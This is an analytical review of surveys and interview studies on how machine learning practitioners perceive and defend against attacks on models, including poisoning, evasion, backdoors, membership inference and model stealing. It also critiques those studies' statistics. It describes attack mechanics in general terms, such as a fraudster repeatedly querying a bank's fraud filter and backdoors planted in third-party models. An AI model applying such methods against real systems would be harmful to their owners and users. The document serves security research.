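One advantage of the questionnaire is that it asked everyone about the same practices. An interviewee might not mention access control because it seemed too obvious, so the interviews may understate the use of ordinary security. The 83 questionnaires can also suggest whether experience makes a difference, which 15 drawings from 11 companies are too few to show.

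### From low awareness to low protection

Boenisch and colleagues argue that even the best methods are of little use if practitioners don't know about them. This is convincing for methods like differential privacy, which developers have to add deliberately. It fits their own data less well as a general explanation for missing defences.

For each of the four attacks, more than half of their respondents had heard of it, but only 10–20% had implemented a defence against it. (The paper describes this group as having "implemented an attack", but the survey question was about solutions to prevent one.) So at least 30% of respondents knew about any given attack but had not implemented a defence. Teaching developers about the attacks would not be enough to get them to implement defences. Grosse and colleagues later found that people with prior knowledge of attacks were more concerned about them,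 but a worried developer may still have no budget or no suitable method.

The awareness score can't show whether awareness leads to protection, because it counts practices that respondents have implemented. Setting up access control, for example, raises the score, so any correlation between the score and protection would partly reflect this overlap. Protection may also lead to awareness, since people can learn about an attack while installing a defence. Nearly three quarters of respondents said they had learned about machine learning security through practice, compared with 30% who named university courses.

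A system may be protected even if its developer doesn't know about the attacks. Several respondents said that their IT department, a security team or whoever deployed the model took care of its security, though others, at companies of all sizes, said that nobody did.

The interviews show that a system can also have some protection that its developers don't recognise, such as a person who reviews data for quality. Once the model is accurate enough, the company may drop the review to save money, without realising that it was also the only check for poisoned records.

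## A questionnaire answered by 139 practitioners, 2022–2023

In *Why do so?* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had experienced a circumvention of their AI systems and what had happened. Twenty-four said yes, but only five of them described an attack on a model. Grosse and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2023 as *Machine Learning Security in Industry*.

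### Who answered

The two lead authors first recruited people they knew, in case the questionnaire still needed changes. They then tried social media posts, but direct messages brought in more people, so they joined Slack communities for machine learning practitioners and wrote to members individually. One community was for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks on models and defences against them, so its members probably know more about attacks than most developers do. Of the 139 respondents, 40 had taken a lecture or intensive course on adversarial machine learning.

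The respondents were not paid. Few women responded at first, so the authors approached women's communities, and women made up 14% of the final sample. About 65% of respondents were machine learning engineers, machine learning researchers or data scientists. The respondents' organisations were in at least 26 countries, but 69% were in the United States or Europe. About a fifth of the organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and about a third had more than 500.

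The paper's title page describes all 139 respondents as "industrial practitioners", but its limitations section says that as many as 35 were academics without industry experience. Such academics have few deployed systems that could be attacked, so the authors think they may have underestimated how common attacks are.

### The questions and the invented attack

The questionnaire had 32 questions in three parts: security, the organisation and the respondent. Respondents first described the most pressing security challenges in their own words, before reading any descriptions of attacks that could influence their answers. They mentioned data problems, such as leaks or sensitive records, 52 times and ordinary security 35 times. They mentioned attacks on models 21 times, including poisoning seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once. One respondent said that traditional attacks "still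 seem to be most prevalent".

Two coders sorted these replies. The Spearman correlation between how often each coder used each code was 0.96, meaning that their rankings of the codes by frequency were nearly the same. The correlation doesn't measure whether they applied the same codes to the same replies.

Respondents next reported any circumventions, estimated their risk of an attack in the coming 12 months and ticked the security measures their organisation used. They then read short descriptions of poisoning, evasion, backdoors, membership inference and model stealing. They rated each one from "irrelevant" to "very relevant" and explained their choice. They could also answer that they didn't know or didn't understand the scenario.

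The questionnaire included a made-up sixth attack, in which someone alters training data "to delete an untrained model". This is impossible, because training data can't affect a model before training, and a table of payments can't delete anything. Some respondents still expressed high concern about it, perhaps because they were careless or because they trusted the researchers not to ask about an impossible attack.

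On average, though, respondents rated the invented attack at 0.26 and the real ones between 1.71 and 2.37. The authors compared the ratings with the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the values in two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The gap between the invented attack and each real one was much too large to be due to chance.

The invented attack's low ratings are weaker evidence of careful reading than they seem. Women's average rating of it was −0.15, which is possible only if some answers were counted as negative numbers. These were probably the "don't know" answers and blanks, which the researchers say they included. Many respondents may therefore have failed to understand the invented attack rather than recognised it as nonsense. A low average for a real attack is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that people dismissed the attack or that they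 couldn't judge it.

Poisoning had the highest average, and the authors say this confirms the ranking by Siva Kumar and colleagues. But they caution in the appendix that every respondent saw poisoning first, because the software couldn't shuffle the attacks. The later attacks may have scored lower because respondents were getting tired.

### From 24 reports to five attacks

The 24 people who reported a circumvention were 17.3% of the sample. The paper later refers to "our 16% exposure", which would be 22 people and may be left over from an earlier draft. Seven people had experienced one circumvention, nine had experienced two to four, and eight had experienced more than four. Together they had experienced at least 65, but the questionnaire asked each person to describe only the most severe one.

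| What the respondent described | People | Share of the 139 |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on the model | 5 | 3.6% |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 | 6.5% |
| A data breach | 6 | 4.3% |
| Another attack on ordinary systems | 4 | 2.9% |

The attacks on ordinary systems included a botnet and intruders who used an organisation's computers to mine cryptocurrency. These were real security problems at organisations that use AI, but the attackers didn't need to know that a model existed. Respondents could report such attacks because the question was about circumventions of "AI based workflows, products or systems" and didn't include a definition of circumvention.

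Three of the five attacks on models were evasion attacks. In one, job seekers used spam to do better with a recruitment system. The other two involved self-driving vehicles, including "image recognition errors leading to dangerous path planning". The respondents doubted that anyone had caused these errors on purpose.

The remaining two were cases of poisoning. One respondent wrote only of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other, in the most detailed account in the study, described employees of a partner company who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". Only the sabotage is poisoning, since stalling reduces the amount of data without making it false.

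Without the two vehicle cases, the total falls to three people, or 2.2%. If all nine unclear replies referred to attacks on models, the total would rise to 14 people, or 10.1%.

Some respondents also mentioned attacks when explaining their ratings. One had seen users try different comments to learn what set off the company's spam and abuse filters, then share the results so that others could get past them. The respondent listed this under membership inference, but it is evasion by trial and error. Another had seen poisoning, evasion and backdoors during a penetration test, which is an authorised attack and so is not evidence of what criminals do.

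### How precise the 3.6% is

Even in a perfectly random sample, the share would differ somewhat from the true rate. A standard method by the statistician Edwin Wilson finds every true rate p that is compatible with the result. For five cases among 139 people, p is compatible if

(0.036 − p)² ≤ 1.96² · p(1 − p)/139.

The left side is the squared gap between the observed share and the assumed rate. The right side is the largest squared gap expected in 95% of random samples. The condition holds for p from about 1.5% to 8%. A random sample of 139 would contain about two cases on average at the lower end and about eleven at the upper end.

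This calculation assumes that every practitioner was equally likely to take part and that the answers were independent. Neither assumption holds, because the authors recruited volunteers through their own contacts and a few online communities. Someone who had suffered an attack might have been more willing than others to answer, or might have been forbidden to discuss it. One person declined to take part for reasons of confidentiality, and the authors believe that many who reported a circumvention did not dare to give details. Two respondents could also have described the same incident, which nobody can check in an anonymous survey. The real uncertainty is wider than the interval, and it's unclear whether the sample overstates or understates the true rate.

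The 3.6% is also a share of respondents, not of companies or models, and it covers anything they had ever experienced rather than a single year. It therefore can't be compared directly with the higher rates in later surveys of companies.

About half of respondents rated their risk of attack over the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high. Later evidence mostly supports the half who weren't worried. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) found "relatively few documented operational incidents" despite extensive research, and says that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to elaborate attacks on a model. However, this is not independent confirmation, because Grosse co-led this paper too and it cites her earlier work for the claim. The paper also reports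 a growing number of incidents involving AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little human involvement.

### Why an attack seemed relevant or irrelevant

The two coders also sorted the explanations people gave for their ratings. The table shows the main reasons and how many times both coders agreed on each. One reply could contain several reasons.

| Attack | Relevant because | Irrelevant because |
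|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | It matters for the application (10); it harms performance (9) | Attackers can't reach the data (14); it doesn't fit the use case (9); no attacker would bother (8) |
| Evasion | It harms performance (11); it leads to wrong decisions (4) | Attackers can't reach the data (11); it doesn't fit the use case (10); no attacker would bother (7) |
| Backdoors | They harm performance (9); they introduce bias (6) | No attacker would bother (14); attackers can't reach the data (12); they don't fit the use case (5) |
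| Membership inference | It exposes data (21); it reveals business information (3); it breaks regulations (3) | It doesn't fit the use case (10); the data isn't sensitive (9) |
| Model stealing | It takes intellectual property (8); it harms the business (5); it helps a competitor (5) | It doesn't fit the use case (13); attackers can't query the model (7) |

Small differences between these counts mean little because the coders did not always agree. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between coders, was 0.79 for the relevance of poisoning but only 0.53 for the irrelevance of membership inference.

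Respondents worried about different consequences for different attacks. Most who thought membership inference was relevant saw it as a privacy problem, though one feared that clients could learn about their competitors. Respondents saw model stealing mainly as a business problem, because a rival could get the results without paying to train a large network. Describing all five attacks to management simply as "security risks" would leave out most of these concerns.

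Across all five attacks, practitioners who dismissed one argued 47 times that an attacker lacked access and 47 times that the attack didn't fit their use case. They doubted the attacker's motive 35 times and cited defences, including human checks of the data, only 17 times. Most thought their systems were safe because of what those systems did and how they ran. If they were right, leaving out adversarial training was sensible.

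Some of these arguments are convincing. One organisation trained its model on clinical studies it ran itself, so an outsider would have struggled to insert false records. Another trained on public data, so finding out that a record was in the training set would reveal little.

Others overlook part of the attack. The most common argument against poisoning was that no outsider could reach the training data, but the saboteurs in the labelling case had access through their work. One respondent dismissed model stealing because the model would probably run on customers' own devices, where attackers could get at it anyway. Attackers would then not need to copy the model through queries, but they could still steal it.

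The questionnaire's wording may have caused some of the confusion about evasion. It described the attack as "altering test data", but an evasion attacker only needs to submit their own input. To many developers, test data means examples stored on a company server to measure accuracy. In line with that meaning, one respondent relied on multifactor login, encryption and logging to prevent changes to the data. Those measures would not stop a fraudster who types a different amount into a payment form. The authors classed five other replies as confused because those replies discussed training data, but didn't consider whether the questionnaire's wording was to blame.

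### Attacks and accidents

Many respondents didn't separate attacks from ordinary failures. Six of those who thought evasion relevant said it was not a security issue, and one suggested "it may be a case of overfitting", where a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Six said the same of backdoors, which could "happen unintentionally". A backdoor attacker deliberately plants an association in a model and knows how to trigger it, though a model can also learn an unwanted association by accident, such as linking fraud to a harmless merchant that happened to have many disputed payments.

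One respondent did distinguish poisoning from an accidental fault. A single malware family had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. The respondent compared this to poisoning but blamed a badly configured filter.

Grosse and colleagues point out that this confusion is older than machine learning. They cite a study in which ordinary computer users did not distinguish attacks from system failures, and another from 1992 in which managers ranked deliberate attacks by outsiders below system failure. They leave open whether practitioners need to distinguish the two.

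For some purposes, practitioners may not need to know whether a failure was an attack or an accident. A self-driving car that misreads a road sign needs a better model, whether the cause is glare or a sticker. The cause matters more for a fraud filter. If a software error has mislabelled some payments, the bank can fix the error and retrain the filter. If a gang has disputed honest purchases to corrupt the labels, it will probably adapt once the bank corrects them, and the bank also needs to find the accounts involved.

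Anyone counting attacks also needs the distinction, which is hard to write down. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, a follow-up that Grosse also worked on, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) define an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. They say that unethical uses of AI are fundamentally different because there is no attacker. Yet their definition doesn't mention an attacker, and they take integrity to mean accuracy and completeness. The badly configured malware filter could therefore count as a security incident if it led to harm. A real poisoning attempt that a reviewer caught before it did harm would not count.

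Pustozerova and colleagues explain that a security report needs more information about the attacker than a safety report does, because security work protects the AI system from malicious people, while safety work protects people from the system. Few victims seem willing to supply that information publicly. The follow-up by Bieringer and colleagues compares nine databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities as of July 2026. Only one, a collection of 32 incidents by Grosse and others, draws on anonymous reports.

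### What went with more mitigations

The authors also looked for factors that predict how many "mitigations" an organisation has, counted from seven options respondents could tick: documentation, guidelines, mitigations, fail-safe plans, a human in the loop, incident response and security testing. A bank with documentation, guidelines and an incident response plan would score three even if its fraud filter had no protection of its own. A bank that had only trained its filter against adversarial examples would probably tick "mitigations" and score one.

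The study analysed the scores using ordinal regression, which estimates whether a higher value on one factor goes with a higher category of an ordered outcome when the other factors stay the same. In the table, p is the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if none existed.

| Factor | Coefficient | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI maturity, from evaluating uses to years in production | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.004 |
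| Number of past circumventions | 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.32 | 0.012 |
| Expected risk in the next 12 months | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.35 | 0.013 |
| Organisation size | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.09 | 0.87 |

The coefficients are on the model's internal scale, so 0.20 doesn't mean a fifth of a mitigation. The interval for organisation size is narrow and centred near zero, so any effect of size was probably small in this sample, even though large companies have more staff to write plans and test systems.

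A separate comparison found that people who had taken a course on attacks reported more mitigations. The main text gives a p-value of 0.0024, but the appendix gives 0.05, which is borderline, so this link is less certain than those with maturity, exposure and expected risk.

The same people were also more concerned about all five real attacks, but not significantly more concerned about the invented one, which suggests the course had not simply made them more worried about everything. The course may have made them less likely to answer "don't know", which would have raised their average ratings even if they were no more worried.

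Respondents at IT security companies were more concerned about backdoors, evasion and membership inference than other respondents, but there were only 15 of them. The paper reports about 60 tests and mentions no correction for multiple testing. Even if none of the factors had any effect, about three of those tests would give a p-value below 0.05.

The study found no factor that predicted who had experienced a circumvention, but only 24 people had, so this is weak evidence that no such factor exists. Healthcare workers reported more than twice as many circumventions on average as other respondents, but there were only 18 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

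Technical and non-technical staff also did not differ significantly in how many circumventions they reported. The paper lists 48 technical and 91 non-technical staff, but these labels are almost certainly swapped, since the engineers, researchers and data scientists alone number about 90. If so, non-technical staff reported more circumventions on average, 0.81 against 0.34. They may have counted more ordinary breaches, but this difference could be due to chance too.

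The links with mitigations don't show what causes what. An organisation may add defences after an attack, but one that tests its security and investigates incidents will also notice more circumventions. For example, one respondent saw three kinds of attack because someone had run a penetration test. Likewise, an organisation may write an incident plan because it expects more risk, or its staff may start to worry while writing one. Organisations with models in production for years have had more time to collect documents and to suffer attacks, although the regression controls for maturity. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to survey the same organisations repeatedly and record whether the attacks or the mitigations came first.

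## Interviews with 21 developers on why defences are not deployed, 2023

Grosse and colleagues used a questionnaire to find which organisations had more mitigations, but it could not show why the others had so few. Mink and colleagues asked 21 data scientists, data engineers and other developers about this in interviews that averaged 80 minutes, and presented the results in August 2023. Nearly half of the participants did not know what adversarial machine learning was. Only one had implemented a defence, only one had tested a model for weaknesses to adversarial attacks, and none monitored a model for them. It is unclear from the paper whether the same person implemented the defence and ran the test.

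The paper sorts the obstacles into three causally linked groups: exposure, assessment and implementation. A developer who has never heard of an attack can't judge its risk, and one who misjudges the risk has no reason to build a defence. Even a developer who judges the risk correctly may lack the time, money or authority to act. In their conference slides, Mink and colleagues drew the three groups as successive barriers between a practitioner and a working defence.

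### Who took part

The researchers advertised the interview on Upwork, a freelancing website, as a job paying 89 dollars for 90 minutes. The advertisement didn't mention security or privacy. This is an advantage over the questionnaires by Boenisch and Grosse, whose unpaid volunteers were probably more interested in the subject than most developers are. *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies* (Kaur, Amft and colleagues, 2022) compared six samples of software developers. The interview study, which shares three authors with that paper, cites the comparison in support of using Upwork.

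Despite the website, only three of the 21 developers described themselves as freelance or self-employed. Twelve had full-time jobs, one worked part-time, three were students and two were looking for work. They lived in 14 countries and were 23 to 37 years old. They had between one and 14 years of experience, with a median of three. Developers like these write and train models, but few decide what a company spends on security.

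Participants needed at least a year of experience with predictive models at a company. They forecast sales, estimated property values, looked for faulty car parts and classified oil reserves. A few worked with text or speech, for example to transcribe conference calls, but the paper's list of projects includes no chatbots. The paper gives no dates for the interviews, which mostly reflect the kinds of systems companies ran before language models spread.

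### Exposure: nobody requires the subject

Machine learning produces more new work than anyone can follow, and one participant said that what you come across is a coincidence. People learned what a project, an employer or a degree required, which almost never included attacks on models. (The paper labels its participants P01 to P21, and these labels are unrelated to the participant numbers in the drawing study by Bieringer and colleagues.)

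Participants thought the clients and managers who set project requirements were unlikely to know or care about adversarial machine learning attacks. Employers required security training, but it covered passwords, phishing and access to data. P03 remembered advice not to write a password on a sticky note. P15 had taken certifications to "convince the big clients" that the company took data privacy seriously, which suggests that clients can get developers to study a subject by requiring it. However, Mink and colleagues knew of no certification in adversarial machine learning that clients could require.

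Three participants had covered machine learning security at university, all in master's programmes. Each could name at least one threat to real systems, but none could describe a concrete defence. Two of the three courses consisted mostly of reading research papers. Participants also found such papers difficult outside university. P02 had to read a paper three or four times to understand it, and P16 said that reproducing published results "is never straightforward". P07 guessed that one practitioner in ten could read academic papers.

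Blogs and podcasts were easier to follow but mostly covered attacks, with little on remedies. P03 had heard a podcast about people who fooled image detection or wrote fake reviews, but had never heard of such attacks in connection with their own work. No participant used blogs or podcasts as a starting point for studying security in more depth, although participants did so for other machine learning topics.

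The field's name also led some participants to confuse it with generative adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other until one produces realistic data. The same confusion may explain a result in the survey by Kakkad and colleagues. Of the eight respondents who had worked with neural networks, only one had used a generative adversarial network, yet four thought that this type had security problems. Kakkad and colleagues take this as a sign that even limited experience can raise concern, but the word "adversarial" seems at least as likely a reason.

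The "nearly half" figure from Mink and colleagues measures something different from the 24% in the survey by Boenisch and colleagues who had never heard of any of four attacks. Boenisch and colleagues asked about individual attacks, while Mink and colleagues asked first about the field as a whole. A person can know about fake reviews without knowing what researchers call them.

It is less clear how much difference exposure would make. After the interviewers explained the attacks, P14 wanted to look for courses on them, whereas P13 still considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to look for a link between background and concern among their 12 respondents. The test gives the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if the two were unrelated. The probabilities were 0.017 and 0.035 for the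 two questions about a security background, and 0.101 and 0.056 for the two about machine learning.

The two p-values, 0.035 and 0.056, fall just either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, so they are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that a security background is associated with concern about attacks and a machine learning background is not. People who already worry about attacks may also choose to study security, in which case a compulsory course would raise concern by less than the association implies.

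### Assessment: good scores and wrong threat models

Participants tested their models before release, mostly with standard performance measures. For the bank's fraud filter, precision is the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the filter blocked. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The bank calculates these scores on past payments that it kept out of training, so they estimate how well the filter will do on similar ordinary payments.

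None of this measures resistance to attack. Ordinary accuracy estimates the probability that f(x, w) = y for a typical payment x. Resistance to evasion is the probability that f(x∗, w) = y for every altered payment x∗ within distance r of x. The second probability can't be higher than the first but can be far lower. A filter with an excellent F1 score may still fail on almost every payment a skilled attacker alters.

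Some teams also tried to break their models by hand. P05 would ask colleagues to type in anything they liked and promise "a treat if you can break the model". Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers, odd formats or complicated sentences. This testing finds careless errors and could reveal weaknesses that a fraudster would find by trial and error, but it is unlikely to find the small, precise changes to inputs that an attacker computes.

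P15 knew about adversarial examples but misjudged them. P15 was an engineer with two years of experience at a company that did data science for clients and offered its models through an exposed API, which let other people's programs send inputs and receive predictions. P15 found adversarial examples concerning, but thought they could happen only "on the backend", meaning on the company's own servers. An intruder who got that far could also change the company's data. Since such a break-in seemed unlikely, P15 thought the risk "shouldn't be very problematic".

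An evasion attacker needs only the access that the company gives its customers, not access to the servers. If P15's model were the bank's filter, a fraudster would submit a payment through the interface and see it blocked. He would change the amount slightly, submit it again and read the new score. If the score had dropped, he would keep the change and try another, such as a different hour or merchant, until a fraudulent payment went through.

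P15's threat model fits a different attack, in which someone poisons a model by editing stored records. That attacker has to reach the records, so server security helps. A company that reasoned like P15 would guard its servers well but leave the interface open to unlimited queries.

Mink and colleagues conclude that P15's system was vulnerable without P15 knowing it. They infer this from published attacks on models behind interfaces like P15's and did not test the system. P15 didn't disclose what the models were for, so it's impossible to say who would have gained by fooling them. P15 was wrong about the access an attacker needs, but the interview isn't enough to determine how large the risk was.

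P08, a data scientist and manager in banking, made a similar mistake about defences. P08's models predicted property prices and credit scores from sensitive financial data, and clients could send inputs to them. P08 trusted the security team to be "a first line of defense", but described that team as relatively isolated and said the two groups had never worked on a project together. A security team that has never looked at the models can block outsiders, but that does not stop a dishonest client who already has permission to query them.

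The paper goes too far in claiming that such a client can extract data unless the bank uses techniques specific to machine learning. A limit on queries is an ordinary measure and would at least slow the client down. P08 didn't mention one, though, and seemed to have no particular measure in mind.

The interviewers then gave everyone a definition and several examples of attacks, and some participants formed the same misconceptions in response. Only a detailed discussion cleared them up. In their questionnaire, Grosse and colleagues gave respondents a short written description of each attack and could not correct anyone who misread it, so some respondents probably rated attacks they had misunderstood.

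### Monitoring, and why attacks go unreported

Several participants did not monitor their deployed models. The others watched for declining performance, which would reveal some attacks by accident. The last two columns of the table are inferences from how the attacks work.

| What participants watched | Attack it might reveal | Attack it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and similar scores | Poisoning that makes the model worse overall | A backdoor, which leaves ordinary inputs alone |
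| Statistics of current data compared with a month earlier (P15's team) | Poisoning with many unusual records | A few altered inputs among many normal ones |
| Complaints from clients (P10) | Errors that harm the client | Model stealing, which harms only the owner |

Suppose the bank handles 500,000 payments a month and a fraudster adds 1,000 trial payments. These make up about 0.2% of the total, too few to shift the monthly statistics noticeably. If 20 frauds then succeed, and the bank eventually learns of all 20, its measured accuracy drops by 0.004 percentage points.

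The bank learns of the losses when customers dispute the charges. But a disputed payment looks the same whether the fraudster searched for a weakness in the filter or got lucky. Staff would record 20 missed frauds and retrain the filter without reporting an attack on a machine learning model. Mink and colleagues cite the difficulty of detection as one reason to think that public reports understate the number of attacks.

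The same problem affects Grosse and colleagues' finding that 3.6% of respondents described an attack on a model, because respondents could describe only attacks that someone had noticed. A lack of monitoring means attacks could go unnoticed, but it isn't evidence that the true rate is high.

Failing to identify attacks may also keep developers from hearing about them, which is where the chain starts. An organisation that never identifies an attack has no incident to show its managers or clients, so they have no reason to include attacks in the next project's requirements. The interviews are consistent with this loop but don't trace it at any single company.

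Larger surveys suggest that poor monitoring was common in those years. *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (2024) reports on a survey of 188 professionals from January to April 2022. About a third of the 160 who answered the question said that fewer than 20% of the deployed projects they knew of had their models monitored. The paper's 95% confidence interval for this figure is less than half a percentage point wide, which is impossible with so few answers. The usual formula gives about seven points either way. The listed options for what people monitored were inputs and outputs, decisions, interpretability and fairness. Anyone who monitored for attacks would have had to write that in under "others", which about 6% chose.

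More teams seem to monitor their models now, though mainly for reasons other than security. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners, 77% of whom monitored systems in production. Of the problems respondents reported, 38% concerned model performance, 25% slow responses, and 11% security and privacy violations such as poisoning and model theft. Some respondents watched for adversarial attacks with tools such as firewalls and security logs, though far less often than they watched accuracy or speed. None of the 21 interviewees had reported watching for attacks this way.

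About 75% of the practitioners who used monitoring had run into problems in production, compared with roughly 48% of those who did not. Monitoring may have revealed problems that practitioners without it missed, but Naveed and colleagues can't rule out that people began to monitor after something went wrong.

### Implementation: separate teams, no owner and a tight budget

Some attacks, such as backdoors, span the whole pipeline, so defending against them requires someone who understands data collection, training and deployment. Few participants understood all three. P13 prepared data but knew little about the models others would build with it. P14 was mostly not involved in gathering data, and P02's team just got the data from the client and trained on it. Several participants considered their data safe because it was internal, without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

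Participants gave different answers when asked who was responsible for securing the models. P17 named the security programmer, P01 the web developers, P11 the security or IT staff, and P20 the owner of the company. P09 said nobody at the companies where P09 had worked cared about it. Only one participant reported a dedicated team for attacks on models.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that, without adequate standards, security depends largely on what individual practitioners know. P20, for example, once removed private information from a dataset without being asked. A less conscientious or busier colleague might have left it in.

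Most of the developers who discussed time said they had too little of it. P17 described projects "squeezed into very short time intervals" that left no energy for defences, and P20 pointed out that someone would have to set aside time just to understand the defences. Loss of accuracy was another obstacle. P11, an analyst in government finance, said that a bank doesn't want to lose money and that the security staff would have to adapt to the model. P17, however, thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the whole project would otherwise collapse. Which view is stronger depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do.

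None of the 21 developers knew of any tool for defending models, although free ones existed. Many hoped to find defences in the libraries and cloud platforms they already used. Grosse and colleagues, by contrast, recruited some of their respondents from the Slack community for one such defence tool, so the two studies reached very different parts of the profession.

The evidence for this third group of barriers is weaker than for the other two. Participants knew from experience what they had studied and how they tested their models, but only one had ever implemented a defence, so most of the answers about obstacles to doing so are predictions. A developer who has never tried adversarial training may overestimate the loss of accuracy or underestimate the computing bill. The statements about separate teams are more reliable because they describe how people already worked.

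### The contractor who expected attacks

P07 was a data scientist with six years of experience who worked with classified military data as a defence contractor. P07 was the only participant who could recall a project that explicitly took attacks on models into account. "We see it all the time," P07 said, and added that the subject "sounds like a boogeyman" to many engineers.

P07's team imposed protection itself and had to persuade others, as clients often left it out of their requirements. When the team raised the matter with private companies that supplied data, their staff would say they had once read a paper about it. P07 was also the only participant who had colleagues specialising in machine learning security to learn from.

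Defence work alone doesn't explain the difference. P13 had also worked for a defence contractor, on radar, and was the participant who considered computer science and cybersecurity separate fields. P13 told the interviewers that no talk at the company's informal lunches had ever dealt with security. P07's specialist colleagues may have mattered more than the sector, but a comparison of two people can only suggest this, and P07 also had three times as much experience as P13.

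P07 had passed the first two barriers but still described the third. P07 said adequate protection would take "three or four very expensive individuals" and millions of dollars a year, and thought this hard to justify on a tight budget. This is good evidence that awareness alone wouldn't get defences deployed everywhere. P07's claim to see attacks all the time is harder to use as evidence, because the paper gives no details of them and an adversary with the resources of a state is unlike any that an online shop or a property website has to expect.

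### What 21 interviews can establish

Mink and colleagues stopped interviewing when no new themes came up. Twenty-one interviews will probably reveal the common barriers but may well miss rare ones. If a barrier affects a share q of practitioners, the chance that a random sample of 21 includes at least one person who has met it is 1 − (1 − q)²¹. This is about 89% for a barrier that affects 10% of practitioners, and about 47% for one that affects 3%.

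The interviews are much less useful for estimating how common a barrier is. One of the 21 participants (4.8%) had implemented a defence. In a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 23%, by Wilson's method. None of the 21 monitored for attacks, but if 13% of all practitioners did, a random sample of this size would include none of them about one time in 20. The participants were also not a random sample. They were young and English-speaking, and had signed up to a freelancing website. *Security Thinking in Online Freelance Software Development* examines why insecure software is more common in freelance development, so recruits from such a site may be less used to thinking about security than other developers. However, most of the participants described work for an employer.

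For most findings, Mink and colleagues say only that "several" or "a few" participants reported them, which is too imprecise to convert into percentages.

More seriously, isolated developers can't reliably report what other teams do. P08's security team may have limited the number of queries per client and logged every query without telling P08. The interviews therefore show that one of the 21 developers had implemented a defence, but not how many of their systems had some protection. Bieringer and colleagues found a related problem in their interviews, where developers had protective measures in place that they had never thought of as security.

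The study also has almost no comparison group, because only one participant had implemented a defence. To show that a barrier prevents defences, researchers would need to find it more often at organisations without defences than at those with them. Isolated teams and short deadlines are common throughout the software industry, and some companies with well-defended models presumably have both. The interviews can therefore show how a barrier could stop someone, as with P15, but not which barrier matters most.

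Some of the findings may not apply to language models. The paper doesn't mention prompt injection, and a developer whose product answers the public in plain text may find it harder to believe that an attacker must first reach the backend. The division of labour that P13 and P14 described depends less on the type of model. It is greater when a company buys its model from a provider, because the people who trained the model and the people who deploy it work for different employers.

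## Whether the attacks that researchers study fit deployed systems

Mink and colleagues treated the lack of defences as a problem and looked for its causes. Other researchers think many companies are right to do without defences, because published attacks often assume access that outsiders lack or require more effort than a criminal would make.

Both sides can be right about the same company. A developer who has never heard of evasion can't have weighed it against other threats, so "neglect" is a fair description of why the company has no defence. But the company may lose nothing by going without one if no outsider can query the model. The earlier surveys mostly recorded what practitioners knew. Whether practitioners were right to leave defences out also depends on what outsiders can reach, how real attackers behave and what a defence costs.

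### What outsiders could reach in 271 projects

Grosse and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 to compare the access third parties have to real systems with the access that researchers assume in their papers. Each participant picked one project and reported whether third parties could reach its training data, read the model's parameters, submit inputs and see outputs.

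In about 33% of the projects, outsiders could submit inputs and see outputs but had no other access. In 25%, outsiders had no access. Another 25% of participants skipped at least one of the four questions. Among those who answered all four, the first two shares are about 44% and 33%.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Share of all 271 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
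| Backdoor with a trigger | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion with a full view of the model | Parameters and inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without that view | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing, membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 35% to 37% |
| Attribute inference, which works out properties of the training data from the parameters | Parameters | 4.8% |

Every attack was possible in some systems, but the authors conclude that research often assumes attackers can do more than they can in practice. Their evidence is strongest for poisoning. In the 2022 questionnaire, the most common argument against poisoning was that attackers couldn't reach the data. In this survey, 71.6% of participants said outsiders had no access to their data.

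Researchers also assume that the attacker can change a lot of the training data. In a review that Grosse and colleagues used, 13 of the 16 poisoning papers described attacks that altered 10–30% of the training data, and the other three described attacks that altered more. If a bank trains its fraud filter on six million payments, an attacker would have to change 600,000 records to alter 10% of them. A gang that disputes 6,000 honest purchases would alter only 0.1%.

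An attacker can sometimes compromise a model even when its training data is closed. Among participants who kept their training data closed, about 17% took more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker could plant records before the company collects them. An attacker would rarely control all of these sources, so the public share is an upper limit on how much of the data they could alter. Of all participants, 48.1% took a third-party model and trained it further on their own data. An attacker could plant a backdoor in such a model beforehand, without access to the company's data.

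### How many queries an attacker gets

The study also argues that research papers assume an unrealistic number of queries. Eight of the 11 papers it considered on black-box evasion described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of participants reported.

This comparison makes the gap look larger than it is, because a system that allows unlimited queries also allows 500. An attack that needs up to 1,000 queries can make them on the 24.1% of systems with a higher limit or none. Reducing the number needed to below 100 would add only another 4.8% of systems.

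The survey reports that its largest group, 36.5%, allowed no queries, but the lowest option in the published questionnaire is "<10". The authors seem to have counted "fewer than ten" as none. A few queries may be enough for an attacker who has rehearsed on a substitute model.

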